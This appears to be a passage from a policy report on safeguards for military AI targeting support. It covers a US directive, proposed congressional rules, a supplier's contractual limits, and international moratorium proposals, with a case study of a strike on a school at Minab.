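The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review process for these weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service study noted that the directive focuses on how operators select and engage targets with an autonomous weapon. That focus would include a drone that chose the workshop by itself, but not software that only proposes the workshop to an analyst, because a person then orders the strike. The House of Representatives wants to extend the directive to such software, a step that Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called a "big change".

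Other rules are more general. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles commit it to traceability and human judgement, but Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* points out that they do not explain what to do when these conflict with the pace of operations. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. Such a framework could show that a model detects vehicles poorly, but it would not find a wrong entry in a database.

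In January 2026 the Pentagon's leaders mainly wanted to adopt AI faster. Their AI strategy that month, which Davidovic quotes, promised agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth said in a speech that he would judge models only on whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. This makes the law the outer limit on how forces use AI, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can establish afterwards that a strike was lawful. Vice President JD Vance was more cautious and urged service members at the Air Force Academy not to concede their decisions to AI.

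The Pentagon has meanwhile cut the staff best placed to carry out checks. From 2021 it developed policies and tools to help commanders understand where civilians are, assess reports of harm and learn from mistakes. Just Security reports that resources for this work have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although the policies formally remain in place. The civilian-protection centre has reportedly closed, and work on the no-strike list has stalled. Several of the safeguards below need such staff, so rehiring them may matter as much as any new rule.

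### Eight safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who could enforce it | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the age of data | Staff rely on stale entries | Software that blocks expired files | Someone resets the date without looking at the building |
| Compulsory vetting | Nobody tests the intelligence | An agency outside the command | Vetters reread the entry they should be testing |
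| Cap on files per reviewer | Reviewers approve in haste | Auditors with the duty roster and the log | An officer signs for a whole list as one item |
| Independent testing | Nobody knows the error rate | The Pentagon's test office | The supplier chooses easy test files |
| Protected logs | Nobody can reconstruct the decision | An inspector who holds a copy | Staff pick their reasons from a menu |
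| Pause after grave civilian harm | The same fault causes another wrong strike | Congress, through a trigger in law | Commanders put off finding that the harm was grave |
| Outside investigation | The force judges itself in secret | A body with legal power to demand records | The Pentagon hands over redacted files, late |
| Moratorium | AI produces errors, or more targets than people can check | Each government, for its own forces | A force describes its AI system as a database |

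An age limit would have helped at Minab only if it had covered the judgement about the building as well as the image, because even the old images should have shown the new walls. A useful rule would block a nomination unless a named analyst had checked the target's label against a recent image in the past, say, 90 days. For a fixed building, this check would take one satellite image and perhaps half an hour of work. Cloud might delay the image for days, but that matters little for a factory. A missile launcher that a drone is filming would meet the limit automatically.

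Compulsory vetting takes more staff. If vetting took an analyst two hours per target, the 13,000 targets of Epic Fury would have needed 26,000 hours, or about 57 analysts working 12 hours a day for every day of the 38-day campaign. Vetting nominations that the force later rejected would take additional time. That is a large staff for one headquarters but a small one for a campaign of that size, and analysts could have vetted most of the first day's targets before the war. Urgent targets would need a shorter procedure, and an auditor would have to watch for commanders who call a target urgent to avoid the full procedure.

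Of these safeguards, a cap on files per reviewer slows targeting the most. At 20 files in a 12-hour shift, each file gets 36 minutes. The force would need 17 reviewers for Epic Fury's average of 340 targets a day and 50 for the thousand on the first day. The cap must also count rejected files. Human Rights Watch wants forces to keep the speed and scale of AI-assisted operations "within the cognitive capacities of users", and a cap would turn that principle into a number an inspector can check. Commanders would probably resist a cap more than an age limit because, according to Just Security, the US military tends to balk at restrictions on pace or scale.

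Independent testing delays each new version of the software. If developers release a version every four weeks and a test takes eight, the force must either work two versions behind or use software that nobody has finished testing. Testing also gives only a partial picture, as Human Rights Watch warns, and data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed that exceptions to a ban on certain autonomous weapons require an error rate no higher than that of trained people. This standard is demanding, but if applied to decision support it would not account for volume. A system that was as accurate as an analyst but nominated ten times as many targets would send reviewers ten times as many wrong nominations. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would do much of the testing, according to the Arms Control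 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Protected logs take little time to keep because software writes most of the entries while people work. The main risk is to secrecy, since a log of images, warnings and approvals would be valuable to an enemy who stole it. Forces can reduce that risk by storing the intelligence separately from the record of who did what.

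Hudson takes the idea of a pause from software engineering, where some teams work with an "error budget" and stop releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed level. Under his "civilian stop rule", credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a suspension of the relevant system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. How much this would disrupt operations depends on which missions count as comparable. Under a narrow definition, the force could have responded to Minab by halting AI-assisted strikes on buildings it knew only from old entries, while still attacking launchers. Halting all strikes for three days would have delayed attacks on about 1,260 targets, based on the average rate over the next 12 days.

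An enemy could fake evidence of civilian deaths to force such a pause. Making the pause depend on the force's own damage assessment would prevent this, and the early assessment of the Minab strike indicated within a week that US forces had hit the school. But commanders would then have a reason not to order assessments, and reportedly nobody ordered the last stage of the Minab assessment.

More than nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had released nothing to the public from its own inquiry. Responsible Statecraft recommends giving outside investigators binding access to records, modeled on international aviation rules. Air accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. In targeting, this approach would be more useful for reform than for judging individuals, so military prosecutors would still need their own inquiries. Investigators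 would have to see secret intelligence, but Congress could limit the exposure by using security-cleared staff from outside the Pentagon and publishing only their findings.

### The objection that safeguards cost lives

Suppose a rule adds ten minutes to every approval, and five missile launchers escape as a result. If each then fires at a crowded base, the delay may cause more deaths than the rule prevents. An opponent without such a rule would keep its advantage in speed for the whole war. This is a strong objection to applying the same procedure to every target.

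The objection that safeguards let targets escape is weaker for fixed sites, where a short delay rarely loses the target and the burden is mostly the extra staff needed. For mobile launchers, a military could measure the effect of each safeguard by running exercises with and without it and counting how many launchers escape.

Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also worried that controls could cause missed opportunities, and expected them to be hard to loosen promptly as the technology improved. A limit that suits this year's software may be too strict for next year's, or too lax if the new version makes more convincing mistakes.

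One option is for Congress to set a general duty in law and leave the specific limits to Pentagon regulations. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, favours a general legal framework that lets the Pentagon adapt quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once oversaw Project Maven, said he understood the military's wish to be left alone but had come to think that Pentagon policy was not enough. Congress could, for example, require a cap on files per reviewer, let the Pentagon set the cap for each type of target, and make officials report every change. Commanders would keep some flexibility, and legislators would know whom to question about the cap.

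### What Congress may require

The House and Senate drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, both include rules on military AI. By mid-October the full House had passed its version for fiscal year 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Zack Cooper and Noah Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators have to merge the two, and Congress usually votes on the result in December or January. Neither version was law in early December.

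The House version covers decision support more clearly. It would require the Pentagon to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary from May, lists approval, testing, human involvement and auditability among the subjects the new policies must address. These policies would apply to the Maven Smart System, but the Pentagon would write the requirements and could decide that one click is enough human involvement. The committee's draft also ordered a framework for deploying new AI models rapidly, which could leave less time for testing.

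The Senate committee's version is more detailed. It would require operators to train in questioning and overriding AI outputs, testers to use realistic conditions, and systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the system". The committee took much of this from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* also uses the phrase and defines it "with respect to a weapon system". The definition suits a drone better than Maven, which does not itself use force. The officers who planned the Minab strike could have called it off at any time before launch, but they had no reason to, because the information in front of them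 was wrong or they had bypassed the warnings.

Both versions would also set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Just Security finds that most of the proposals focus on technical failures and few require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on software. If Maven correctly displayed an outdated entry, officials could argue that the software had worked and that Minab was not an AI incident. To prevent this, Congress could require a report whenever AI contributed to a strike that harmed civilians, even if nothing malfunctioned.

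Some separate Senate bills would go further on particular points. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) counts "intelligence support to lethal targeting" as a high-consequence use of AI, and would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. In the workshop example, a conflict between "drone assembly" and "tractor repair" could then go automatically to someone other than analyst A. A bill by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton would make the Pentagon study when AI improves or weakens its staff's performance, which could supply some of the missing evidence on lost skills.

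Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) addresses accountability most directly. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets, and would require a designated commander to answer for each engagement "or class of engagements". An investigator would then know from the start which commander was answerable. However, a force could treat a whole campaign as one class and designate a general who had never heard of the target. Naming a commander would be more useful if the law also required that commander to have reviewed the target's file, or to have set the limits under which someone else reviewed it.

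None of the Senate bills limits the pace of strikes or requires a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm, according to Just Security. They also include little about the use of AI in the early steps of targeting, when someone decides what a building is. Even if all of them became law, they would require better records and testing but would not limit how many targets one person may approve.

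### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict military AI through their contracts. Anthropic tried to limit the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from military contracts.

Anthropic's side can argue that a developer knows its model's weaknesses and may refuse to sell it for work it does unreliably, particularly where the law has not caught up. The Pentagon can reply that voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and that commanders cannot let a supplier decide during a war which lawful orders its software will support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms for using its technology. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*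 describes a related fear that contractors could arbitrarily shut off or restrict systems they license to the military.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's response. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked most of the measures against Anthropic, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for the company's public criticism, and in August she ruled the blacklisting illegal. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a procurement law, because the judges did not want to force the military to keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. That order did not settle whether the designation was lawful. By December the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, so the California win had not restored the company's limits.

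Those limits would have done little to protect the people at Minab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. The limits did not cover decision support when a person approves the target, and a supplier cannot enforce limits on uses it cannot see.

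The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. It signed a contract with OpenAI, and in June its AI chief said in a sworn declaration that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war, according to Just Security. The forces using those workflows used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. A legal limit would bind every supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate draft would ban the use of AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, or to track people in the United States. Those bans closely resemble the two limits Anthropic wanted.

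### International proposals

No treaty deals specifically with AI decision support. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States published in November 2023, is not binding. Human Rights Watch objects that it and similar documents go no further than "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties. A United Nations group has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without producing a binding agreement.

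Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe three ways to handle decision support: add it to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. They think the evidence could justify any of these and the choice will depend on political will, but they ask states to consider a separate process. The case for one is that decision support carries a distinct risk, that people will rely on it too much, and that it affects every phase of targeting. A definition of human control written for a drone may not address either problem, as the Senate draft shows. Separate talks could address vetting, records and the time for review, but they would have to start from the beginning, while states have already spent years discussing how people supervise machines in the existing talks.

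In June, Human Rights Watch proposed a moratorium on any use of AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states exclude unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights, ensure that humans make informed decisions, and make systems predictable, explainable and traceable. Of the eight safeguards, the moratorium would be the surest to stop software from producing targets faster than people can check them. It would also stop uses that might protect civilians, unless states exempted them. Forces would return to methods that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

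Other countries would struggle to verify compliance with a moratorium on AI targeting. Inspectors cannot tell from outside whether an analyst found a building with a model or a map, whereas they can count missiles. A government could also dispute that the moratorium applied to its software, for example by describing it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, as Israel has described Lavender. A state that complied might fear that its opponent had not. A force's own inspectors could more easily enforce a narrower ban on striking buildings that only software has identified, because they could check the log for another source.

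Rival powers could promise each other that a human will always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If they put nothing in writing, neither could point to a definition of "involved" or accuse the other of a specific breach. Even a written promise might add little, because the Minab strike would have satisfied it if Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision.
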